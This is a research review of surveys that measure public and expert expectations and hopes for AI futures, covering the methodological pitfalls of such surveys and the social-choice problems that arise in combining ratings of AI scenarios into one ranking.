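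The published survey questions about the four worlds cover which one people want, but not which one they expect. The survey therefore gives only desirability, the vertical position on a judgement map. It doesn't show whether people who wanted a caring region thought they had any chance of getting one.

### The criticality map of AI

*What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (Brauner, Hick and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements of both the plausibility and the desirability of AI developments. Four experts in technology forecasting drew up 38 short statements, each beginning "AI will". The team then asked 122 people in Germany whether each development would happen and whether it would be good. Because participants rated single statements, the study shows how to map judgements of AI but not how people judge whole scenarios.

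Respondents answered both questions on four-point scales, and the team converted the four possible answers to −100, −33, +33 and +100 per cent. The resulting scores are average positions on this scale, not probabilities. The likelihood score of 60.7 per cent for "be hackable" corresponds to an average answer of about 3.4 out of 4, and a score of zero lies halfway between the two middle answers.

| AI will… | Likelihood | Evaluation | Quadrant |
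|---|---|---|---|
| Be hackable | +60.7 | −79.2 | Likely, bad |
| Destroy more jobs than it creates | +26.2 | −64.5 | Likely, bad |
| Increase economic performance | +51.9 | +29.0 | Likely, good |
| Promote innovation | +49.2 | +49.7 | Likely, good |
| Lead to more leisure time for everyone | −19.1 | +21.9 | Unlikely, good |
| Control and guide our private life | −2.7 | −76.0 | Unlikely, bad |
| Lead to the downfall of society | −45.9 | −63.4 | Unlikely, bad |

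In a shorter account for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Brauner, Hick and colleagues explain how to use the map. Statements in the lower half show which concerns researchers should address, and those in the upper left show where people expect AI to fall short of what they want. Large gaps between likelihood and evaluation, the biggest of which is for "be hackable", also deserve attention because they may cause uncertainty among the public.

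A count from the full table of results gives 13 statements rated likely and bad, 15 unlikely and bad, five likely and good, and five unlikely and good. This balance depends on which statements the experts wrote, and a different workshop could have produced more hopeful ones, so the counts don't show that Germans expect AI to be mostly harmful.

The positions of some statements are also uncertain. Answers typically varied by about 60 points around the average, so even if the 122 participants had been a random sample, each score would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Thirteen of the 38 statements lie so close to a dividing line that they could belong on the other side. The team cites "create cultural assets" as a positive but unlikely development, but its table gives that statement an evaluation of −10.4.

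Brauner and colleagues didn't use a random sample. They sent the survey link through email, messaging services and social networks. Two-thirds of the respondents were women, and the average age was 34. The researchers acknowledge that the respondents were fairly young and educated and don't represent the German population. The likelihood scores are also at least three and a half years old. The study's main value is its method, which larger German studies have since used.

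People who trusted AI more rated the statements as more likely on average but evaluated them slightly less favorably. The team concludes that distrustful people find AI's effects more attractive but doubt that they will happen. A less surprising explanation is that average evaluations may mainly reflect how harshly people judge bad outcomes, since respondents disliked most of what the 38 statements describe. Averaging the hopeful and worrying statements separately would help to settle this.

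### When detail makes a story convincing

Adding events to a story can't make it more probable, but people often judge as if it could. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

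Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

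Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many participants took "probable" to mean something like "believable", and so weren't making an error of logic. They showed that far fewer people went wrong when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Hertwig later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that the error still occurred with some versions of the counting question.

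The fallacy concerns probability, so a reader can reasonably find *Quiet Handover* more plausible once it explains why ministries gave up control. A planner who reads her score as a probability is making a mistake. Detailed scenarios will also have an unfair advantage over sketchy ones in the same set. Organisers can keep the stories equal in length and number of events. They can also show half the readers only the outcome and the other half the full story, then report how much the detail added to the scores.

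### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking means believing something is more likely because one wants it. Francis Irwin tested this in 1953 with packs of ten cards. He told people how many of the cards were marked. Drawing a marked card won a point in some rounds and lost one in others. People predicted a marked card more often when it would win them a point, although the odds were the same.

Later researchers found the effect harder to reproduce than its reputation suggests. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called it "elusive" in the title of a 1995 paper. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in 2007 and found good evidence that wishes affect yes-or-no predictions like Irwin's, but much less evidence that they affect numerical estimates of likelihood.

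Brauner and colleagues found a weak, statistically non-significant correlation (0.215) between the average likelihood and average evaluation of the 38 AI statements. This doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because averages can hide it. Suppose half the readers love scenario A and hate scenario B, the other half feel the opposite, and everyone rates the plausibility of the scenario they love at 7 and the one they hate at 3. Both scenarios then average 5 for plausibility, so the group's map shows no link between plausibility and desirability, even though the two are linked in every reader's own ratings.

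Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation within each person and report how it varies. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove wishful thinking, since people may come to like a future because they think it is coming. A proper test would follow Irwin and change only the reward. For example, two groups could read the same story about AI replacing translators, with the translators receiving generous pensions in one version and nothing in the other. If readers rated the replacement as more plausible in the version with pensions, wishful thinking would be the likely cause, unless they thought the pensions would make the replacement easier to carry out.

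### Wording and order

In 1940, Donald Rugg asked Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62 per cent said no. When he asked a similar group whether it should forbid them, only 46 per cent said yes. Not allowing and forbidding are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found that the gap remained, although Americans had become more tolerant by then.

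Scenario texts contain far more loaded words than a single question. The Dutch team tried to describe all four worlds positively, yet the Global Market text told readers that everyone must look after themselves. On the criticality map, respondents gave "AI will act responsibly" an evaluation of −41.5, although responsible behaviour sounds like a good thing. They may have thought it meant that AI would take over responsibility from people.

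Interviews like those in the Dutch project catch many such problems, especially when people explain a scenario back in their own words. Researchers can also have a supporter and an opponent of the worldview each write a version of the scenario, then give each version to half the sample. If the ratings differ a lot between the versions, they depend heavily on the wording.

Question order also affects answers. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 37 per cent agreed when this question came first, but about 73 per cent agreed when they had just been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, because refusing then seemed unfair. Schuman and Presser found the same pattern in 1980, with 55 and 75 per cent agreeing.

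A reader who has just finished a story about AI wiping out jobs may rate a mildly unequal future more favourably. Brauner and colleagues shuffled their 38 statements for each person, and the Dutch survey shuffled its four descriptions. Shuffling prevents any one scenario from consistently benefiting from its position, but earlier scenarios can still affect how people rate later ones. To measure this effect, researchers can compare ratings from people who saw a scenario first with ratings from people who saw it last. They should also vary whether people rate plausibility or desirability first, since someone who has just called a future dreadful may find it harder to rate it as plausible.

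### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no opinion about a subject until a researcher asks. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many switched sides between interviews that their answers looked almost random, even though the national totals barely changed.

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. When *The Washington Post* asked about the fictional act in 1995, 43 per cent gave an opinion.

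People are likely to give such answers about advanced AI, because few have thought about whether AI should, for instance, "control our dying", one of the statements on the criticality map. The four-point scales had no middle option, so anyone who answered had to lean one way. Brauner and colleagues accept that quick feelings may have shaped the answers to such short statements, but add that feelings also influence what people do with technology.

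The Dutch results look steadier. The repeat survey used the same material in face-to-face interviews, and the average points for each world were within two of the original. But it interviewed different people, so it can't show whether any individual would give the same answer twice, which is the problem Converse found.

Organisers can offer a "no opinion yet" answer and report how many people choose it. They can also ask a subsample to rate the same scenarios again a few weeks later. If many ratings of *Common Dividend* change sharply, say from 8 to 3, without relevant news in between, the average may still describe the group, but the individual ratings are too unstable to sort people into camps.

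## What have people said about AI futures when asked in this way?

No published survey appears to have asked the public to rate a full set of worldview-based AI stories. The closest evidence comes from surveys about short statements, such as "AI creates many jobs", and from a few studies in which people wrote or rated brief stories. Short statements leave out how a future comes about and who is worse off because of it, so responses to them are mostly first reactions.

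### The German public and the academics

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. (The abstract gives 1,110, but the researchers recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100.) A panel company chose the public sample to resemble the population in age, gender, social position and region. The researchers recruited the academics through their own networks and lists of recent authors, and 77 of the academics lived in Germany.

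The journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in April 2026, but Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026) dates the survey to early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do or cause within ten years. They rated each statement on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, risk to society, usefulness, and value (whether it would be positive or negative if it came true), which is close to desirability. The likelihood question is stricter than a plausibility question because it asks whether something will happen.

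The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which one step of the original scale is 40 points. It left out the ratings of risk to society because they closely followed the personal ones.

| Average over all statements | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics expected more from AI, saw less risk and more benefit in it, and were less negative overall. All four differences are statistically significant but modest. The gap in value is about 16 points, or two-fifths of a step on the scale, and even the academics' average is slightly below neutral.

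The averages conceal a larger difference in where the statements fall on a judgement map. Counting from the published scores for each statement gives this result:

| Position on the map | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and good | 29 | 11 |
| Likely and bad | 22 | 32 |
| Unlikely and good | 3 | 5 |
| Unlikely and bad | 16 | 23 |

One statement falls exactly on the academics' dividing line for likelihood. For the public, the largest group is developments that people expect but don't want. As on the criticality map, the counts depend on which statements the team chose, although it tried to cover the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education.

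### Where they agree and where they differ

The academics and the public both disliked 37 of the 71 statements and both liked 15. Of the remaining 19, the academics liked 18 that the public disliked, including AI teaching students, flying aeroplanes on its own and deciding on medical treatments. The public liked one that the academics narrowly disliked, AI preventing crimes.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: academics | Likelihood: public | Value: academics | Value: public |
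|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 | −92.1 | −66.1 |
| Supervises our private life | +61.1 | +55.6 | −66.7 | −50.6 |
| Carries out medical diagnoses | +79.0 | +47.0 | +60.5 | +16.0 |
| Improves our health | +69.3 | +19.7 | +56.0 | +23.8 |
| Destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| Creates many jobs | +16.0 | −30.5 | +44.0 | −4.9 |
| Makes political decisions | +4.0 | −17.0 | −29.3 | −50.2 |
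| Can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| Destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |

Brauner and colleagues name medical diagnosis as an area where academics and the public converge, and political decisions as a point of tension. But the two groups' ratings of AI's value differ by 45 points for diagnosis and only 21 for political decisions. They converge on diagnosis only in the sense that both lean the same way, and the academics are far keener on AI diagnosis than the public.

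Both groups think loss of control would be bad, to almost the same degree, but the public thinks it will probably happen and the academics think it probably won't. A scenario about runaway AI would therefore fall in different quadrants of the two groups' maps.

In the last row of the table, the public's score for AI destroying humanity is less negative than the academics', although the preprint's text describes the reverse. The public's average of −43.4 corresponds to about 2.4 on a scale where 1 is the worst answer, which is surprisingly mild for human extinction. Some members of the panel, who received about one euro each, may have clicked without much thought, and random answers pull an average towards zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the panel would have had to answer at random if the attentive respondents had felt as strongly as the academics, and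 everyone in the sample had passed an attention check.

The public's average ratings are closer to the middle than the academics' on most statements. Brauner and colleagues take the academics' wider spread as a sign of more differentiated views, but it may also mean that the academics read the statements more carefully. Sample size is another possible reason. Each participant rated 15 statements, so about 232 members of the public but only about 25 academics rated each one. With so few raters, an academic average can easily be off by 20 points by chance, and these errors widen the spread. The academics also answered in English and the public in German.

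Petrova reports that the team also clustered the statements by how people had rated them. One cluster contained supportive systems, such as health monitors and tools for planning cities, and both groups generally approved of these. The other contained systems that act on their own in areas such as politics and war, which the public was quicker to treat as a severe threat. This hints that readers of scenarios may care more about whether AI advises or decides than about which sector it works in.

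### Risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also asked whether academics and the public weigh risks and benefits differently. They fitted a simple formula to each group, using each person's average ratings:

value = a + b × risk + c × benefit

For the academics, the model of perceived value has an intercept of −10.1 and coefficients of −0.195 for risk and 0.623 for benefit. For the public, the intercept is −3.6 and the coefficients are −0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit. Ten extra points of perceived risk lower an academic's value rating by about 2 points and a member of the public's by nearly 4. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk among the academics and about twice as much among the public. The team concludes that experts discount risk.

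The formulas also make it possible to ask how much this difference in weighting matters, and the answer is very little. Suppose the academics kept their own weights but saw AI as the public does, with a risk of 34.7 and a benefit of −5.2:

−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) ≈ −20

That is almost exactly the public's actual average of −19.7. The groups' overall verdicts differ almost entirely because they see different risks and benefits, rather than because they weigh them differently. The difference in weights is also less certain than it looks, because the weight on risk was nearly the same in both groups (−0.483 and −0.504) when the team repeated the analysis with statements instead of people as the unit.

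The question was about risk "for yourself personally", so a professor of machine learning and a call-centre worker can give different answers about job losses and both be right. The team also cites earlier work on nanotechnology in which differences between experts and laypeople reflected values as well as gaps in knowledge. The different answers therefore don't show that the public has simply misjudged the risks and needs better information.

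The same kind of gap exists in the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 76 per cent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24 per cent of US adults. Among the adults, 43 per cent expected harm and a third were unsure. The experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years (73 per cent against 23 per cent). Both groups were sceptical about AI in news and elections. The sizes of these gaps can't be compared with the German ones, because the US figures are differences between shares of people and the German figures are differences between average positions on a scale.

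### Germany and China

The same team gave the 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*). They recruited through their own networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. Half the German participants were 25 or younger, half the Chinese were 28 or younger, and most people in both groups had a degree.

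The Chinese participants gave the statements an average value of +19.7, and the German participants gave them −11.9. The Chinese participants also saw less risk (3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). The German participants thought the developments somewhat more likely (22.2 against 11.9), but that difference could be due to chance.

Different perceptions account for only about half of this gap in value. If the Germans had seen the same risks and benefits as the Chinese, their own formula would have put them at about +4, about 15 points below the Chinese average. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government, which earlier studies link to positive views of AI, may explain the rest, but they didn't measure it.

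German and Chinese respondents differed sharply on single statements. The Germans expected AI to decide who gets a loan (+57.6), while the Chinese didn't (−23.8). The Chinese gave AI knowing "my secrets" a mildly positive average rating (+16.7), but every German who rated it gave the most negative answer possible.

"Every German" means about eleven people, however, because each participant again rated only 15 statements. The German public survey shows how unreliable results from so few people can be. On the statement that AI "explains its decisions", the small German sample gave a value of +75.0, the German public +5.6 and the Chinese sample +33.3. The two German samples differ more from each other than either does from the Chinese sample. The researchers warn readers to treat the positions of single statements with caution and note that nationality is a crude stand-in for culture.

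Across the 71 statements, the German public and the academics agreed more closely about value (a correlation of 0.855) than about likelihood (0.734). The German and Chinese participants also agreed more about value (0.629) than about likelihood (0.419). This seems to go against the idea behind worldview-based sets, that people differ deeply in what they want.

Part of the agreement comes from the statements themselves. Hardly anyone, whatever their worldview, wants criminals to misuse AI, so including statements about misuse guarantees some agreement about values. *Common Dividend*, the invented story of a world tax on AI companies, would leave more room for disagreement because it includes things that different readers would want or dread, such as equal payments and a powerful tax authority.

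### When people expect big changes

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) instead described six large developments to 1,026 people in Sweden and asked whether and when they expected each one. About 83 per cent expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years, while 41 per cent expected mass unemployment and 28 per cent expected a superintelligence that nobody can control. The shares expecting worse democracy, higher living standards and general AI fell in between. People who expected general AI tended to place it more than 20 years away.

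Asking for a date is helpful because two people may both call *Quiet Handover* likely, while one expects it during her own career and the other during her grandchildren's. The Swedish survey covered expectations but not wishes, so it supplies only one axis of a judgement map. The six answers are also not six separate futures, since medical breakthroughs and mass unemployment could easily happen together.

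*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Americans about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. Its main samples were 2,401 US adults, some questioned in 2021 and the others in 2023, with an additional sample in 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, and 38 per cent supported giving it legal rights if it existed.

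These answers are dated, and most of the respondents had used chatbots for a few months or not at all. They still illustrate a problem with desirability ratings. Someone can want nobody to build sentient AI and also want people to treat it decently once it exists. A single score for "a world with sentient AI" would mix those two views.

### Stories from the public

*Anticipating Impacts* asked 119 Europeans to write about generative AI and the news. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), a later study by the same team, asked 106 people in the United States to write short fictional stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots on individuals and society. The writers then explained why these effects mattered and how they related to their own values.

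That last step is rare in this field and useful for building a scenario set. A story in which a widower talks to a chatbot every evening may come from someone who values companionship and finds it comforting, or someone who values human contact and finds it sad. Without the explanation, a researcher would have to guess which. The 106 writers are not a representative sample of Americans, though.

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) asked members of the public to judge stories instead of writing them. The study used GPT-4 to write pairs of short scenarios about harm from generative AI in the media, one with and one without the EU's rule that AI-generated content must be recognisable as such. It then asked 234 people to rate how severe, plausible and widespread the harm was, and how far it fell on vulnerable groups. Participants thought the rule helped with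 harms to work and well-being but did little for social cohesion or security.

This study comes closest to rating AI scenarios for plausibility, and its paired design is worth copying. The two versions are meant to differ in only one way, so a difference in their ratings is easier to interpret than a difference between two unrelated stories. But every scenario was about harm, so people could say how bad a future was but not that they would welcome it. Raters also learned about the rule's effect from a story in which a language model had already determined that effect.

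The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has the widest geographical reach with its Global Dialogues. In each round, about a thousand people from around 70 countries answer questions online and respond to one another's statements. Most questions are about specific hopes, fears and uses of AI, such as whether people trust chatbots or turn to them for emotional support. Participants don't compare complete futures, so the project is more useful for finding scenario themes than for rating scenarios. It could fairly easily collect ratings too, for instance by showing each participant two short stories about different futures and asking which future they would rather live in.

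### Do people expect the futures they want?

On average, the German public's ratings of how likely and how good the 71 statements seemed were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.054. Among the academics the correlation was 0.272, a weak tendency to expect the better developments. It was similarly weak in the earlier criticality map, which had 38 statements.

Researchers can also compare people instead of statements, by asking whether those who expect more from AI tend to be more positive about it.

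| Group | Correlation between a person's average likelihood and average value |
|---|---|
| German academics survey | 0.393 |
| German public | 0.039 |
| German convenience sample | 0.017 |
| Chinese convenience sample | −0.212 |

Only the academics' figure differs reliably from zero. Wishful thinking could explain it, but so could people choosing to work on applications they think are both useful and achievable. Chance may also play a part, because each person saw a different set of 15 statements, and someone who drew several about health would give higher scores for both likelihood and value.

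These figures don't include the within-person correlation, which would show whether each participant expects the developments she likes. Someone could calculate it from the team's public data, because every participant rated 15 statements on both scales.

The other surveys loosely fit the German pattern. Swedish respondents mostly expected medical breakthroughs, which nearly everyone would welcome, and American respondents expected sentient AI, which most of them wanted to ban. People evidently can expect a future they dislike. This supports the method, because if everybody expected what they wanted, the two axes of a judgement map would measure the same thing.

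### Who gives which answers

Experts gave more favourable answers than the public in both Germany and the United States, but they also differed from the public in income, education and, in Germany, age and gender. (Of the 119 academics, 93 were men, and half were under 37, while the public's median age was 51.) In Sweden, a statistical analysis sorted respondents into optimists (47 per cent), ambivalent people (42 per cent) and sceptics (11 per cent). The optimists had more education and rated their own knowledge of AI more highly.

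The link with education doesn't always run in this direction. Brauner and colleagues cite one survey in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another, across 20 countries, in which men, younger people and the better educated were more positive about it. Knowing more may make people more enthusiastic about some uses and more worried about others. If so, whether a single attitude score rises or falls with knowledge will depend on what the survey asks about.

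In the small German sample, age, gender and readiness to use new technology had no clear link with how people valued the 71 statements. General attitude to AI correlated with these valuations (0.489), but the two measures capture almost the same thing. More importantly, neither study measured worldviews. The public survey included questions about readiness for technology and trust in other people, but none about equality, freedom or order. It therefore can't show whether an egalitarian and an individualist would place the same statement in different quadrants, which is what designers of a worldview-based set most need to know.

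### Have the answers changed?

Very little evidence covers the period in which AI has advanced fastest. Of the surveys described here, only the American survey of sentient AI repeated its questions. Between 2021 and 2023, people became more inclined to see minds in AI and more opposed to building AI with minds. The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds may explain these changes, but so may the wave of news coverage that followed it.

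The German answers date from the start of 2023, and some are now out of date. The academics thought it only slightly likely that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years (+18.5), while the public thought it fairly likely (+44.0). In 2026, the public's guess looks better. A respondent today might also read the statement as a description of something she has already seen rather than as a prediction.

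Comparing the 2023 answers with the older criticality map won't show whether views have changed, because the team changed the statements, the rating scale and how it recruited participants. Repeating the 71 statements with a new German sample would show this, and it would cost little, since the team has published the questionnaire and the original panel needed about ten minutes to complete it. Researchers could also show half the participants two or three full scenarios at the end, to see whether people who fear AI when rating one-line statements still fear it when a story explains who is in charge.

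## Can one ranking represent people with different worldviews?

A single ranking based on desirability ratings fairly represents which futures people prefer if nearly everyone agrees. If people with different worldviews want different futures, the ranking may depend more on how it is calculated than on anyone's opinion.

The simplest method is to rank the scenarios by their average rating, but an average can hide division, as the ratings of *Quiet Handover* showed. On a scale from −3 (dreadful) to +3 (wonderful), the average is 0 if half the raters choose each end, and also if everyone chooses 0. A government that pursued the scenario would meet furious opposition in the first case and indifference in the second.

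### When majorities go round in circles

Majority voting avoids averages, because it only counts how many people prefer each of two futures. But it can fail in a different way. Suppose three groups of equal size compare three futures: publicly controlled AI (A), open decentralised AI (B) and no general AI (C).

| Group | Order | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | A, B, C | They want everyone to benefit from general AI, and prefer a disorderly version to none |
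| Decentralisers | B, C, A | They fear concentrated power most, so they would rather have no general AI than let the state run it |
| Abstainers | C, A, B | They want nobody to build it, but if somebody does, they want a government in charge |

Each ranking makes sense by itself, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Planners and Abstainers prefer A to B, Planners and Decentralisers prefer B to C, and Decentralisers and Abstainers prefer C to A, so two-thirds of the people hold each preference. Whichever future a government chose, two-thirds would prefer a particular alternative.

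According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle, the "paradox of voting", in 1785. It lets the organisers determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes, because the future they hold back until the last round always wins. If A faces B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

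Cycles need a particular mix of opinions. If nobody allows ties, three people can rank three futures in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these (about 5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. Real opinions aren't random, though, so cycles may be more or less common among real readers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a paper on training language models, proves that any set of options containing a majority cycle also contains a cycle of three. With five scenarios, researchers can therefore check for cycles by looking at ten groups of three. The paper also shows that no single score can represent cyclic preferences, because if A scores more than B and B more than C, then A must score more than C.

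### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns people's individual rankings into one group ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a proper ranking, which may include ties but not cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
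- There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are three or more options. With only two options, majority voting meets them.

Arrow's theorem is about procedures that must handle any rankings people might have. Researchers who have already collected their answers have only one set of rankings, and it may contain a clear winner. If 80 per cent of every group put A first, the theorem gives no reason to doubt that A is the most popular future. But it does mean that organisers can't promise in advance that their method will always give a sensible ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers conclude that "the will of the people" is an illusion, while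 others think it unreasonable to demand all five conditions. Organisers who want a ranking have to take the second view and decide what to give up.

### Borda count: the choice of scenarios matters

The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. This always produces a ranking, but it violates Arrow's last condition, because where a person ranks C affects how many points A and B receive. In the three-group example, each future comes first once, second once and last once, so all three tie.

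The choice of scenarios can change the winner even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 readers compare only A and B, and 60 prefer A. With one point for each first place, A wins by 60 to 40. The organisers then add B2, a variant of B in which city councils help run the open systems. Everybody thinks B2 is slightly worse than B.

| Future | Points from 60 readers (A, B, B2) | Points from 40 readers (B, B2, A) | Total |
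|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| B2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B now wins, although 60 of the 100 readers still prefer A to B. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that the Borda count doesn't always choose such an option. Organisers could easily cause this problem by accident. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, gave each of its five scenarios two endings. A team with more ideas about one kind of future will naturally write more versions of it.

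Asking people to compare scenarios in pairs doesn't avoid the problem if analysts use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with enough comparisons, this model ranks options as a Borda count would. AI developers use the same model when they train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. Adding near-duplicate answers can therefore change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

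The Borda count also favours options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that critics think this rewards blandness. For AI futures it may be an advantage, since people who lose a vote about their whole society can't easily move to another.

People can manipulate a Borda count by putting their favourite's strongest rival last. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was for honest people. Members of the public have little reason to rank dishonestly in an anonymous survey, but stakeholders have more reason to if they know that a ministry will read the ranking.

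### Adding up ratings: do people share a scale?

Unlike rankings, ratings record how strongly people feel. Adding them up drops Arrow's assumption that only the order of people's preferences counts, but it satisfies all five of his conditions if those are applied to ratings. Arrow made the assumption because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

Here are possible ratings from the three groups, on the scale from −3 to +3. The last two columns show what happens if Decentralisers keep the same order but use the whole scale.

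| Future | Planners | Decentralisers | Abstainers | Total | Decentralisers, whole scale | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| C | −3 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wins with the original ratings, and B wins with the new ones. If Decentralisers care less about AI than the other groups, A may be the right winner. But if they care just as much and are reluctant to use extreme numbers, B is the more reasonable winner. We can't tell from the ratings which is true. The Dutch trial of scores from 1 to 100 had the same problem.

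Analysts can stretch everyone's ratings to cover the same range, but this assumes that everyone cares equally about the outcome. It also makes each rating depend on the other scenarios. If the organisers add a scenario about human extinction, nearly everyone will put it at the bottom of their scale, which will squeeze their other ratings together. The amount of squeezing will differ between people, so the group's ranking of two other scenarios can change. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to escape Arrow's result unless those strengths can be compared between people.

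People could also grade each future in words, as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the analysts could rank the futures by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they apply to grades instead of rankings. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result very like Arrow's applies. The median can also hide a large unhappy minority. If 51 people grade a future as excellent and 50 grade it as terrible, its median grade is excellent.

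Researchers could instead ask everyone to rate life today on the same scale as the futures, then count how many people rate each future above it. This compares each person's ratings only with their other ratings. The count treats a slight improvement the same as an enormous one, but it doesn't require researchers to claim they can measure the difference.

### Restricting the options

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The winner is then the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. A set of AI scenarios that differed only in the speed of development (halt, slow, fast) might come close to meeting these conditions. Someone who most wants a halt but prefers fast progress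 to slow, to get the disruption over with, would violate the second condition.

This remedy gives up Arrow's first condition, because it works only for certain rankings. It would not help the three groups. On a line of three options, nobody ranks the middle one last, but each of A, B and C is some group's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Worldview-based scenarios are hard to place on a single line because they differ in several ways. Organisers could write scenarios that differ only in speed, but the set would then leave out the disagreement about who controls AI.

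The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to Black's pattern, which makes them easier to combine. Cutting the list to two futures also prevents cycles, but whoever picks the pair can then pick the winner, because A may beat B but lose to C.

### Reporting each group separately

Organisers can also publish the results without merging them. Showing the spread beside each average, as on a judgement map, reveals disagreement but not who is on each side. Reporting each worldview group's ranking separately shows who disagrees with whom. The three-row table of Planners, Decentralisers and Abstainers shows that every future is ranked last by at least one group, which no single ranking could show.

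The difficulty is deciding who belongs to which group. Researchers who measure worldviews with separate questions can define the groups before they look at the ratings. If they use software to form groups from the ratings, the result may depend on the software's settings.

Polis, an online consultation tool, groups people who vote similarly. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Anthropic used it with about a thousand American adults to help draft a set of principles for a language model. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters. He points out that the software can report only two to five groups, yet official reports and the press often treat the number of groups as a discovery about the public. The software also builds each grouping from the previous one, so nobody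 can reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis afterwards.

Separate reporting also works well when the public consists of a few blocs whose members think alike. But if each person holds a different mixture of views, three group averages describe the public badly and make it look more polarised than it is.

### Finding statements that win support across groups

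Another approach is to stop ranking whole futures and look for statements that opposing groups both accept. Researchers call this "bridging". The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis does it, and presents the method as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

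(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, instead takes the lowest approval rate among the groups.

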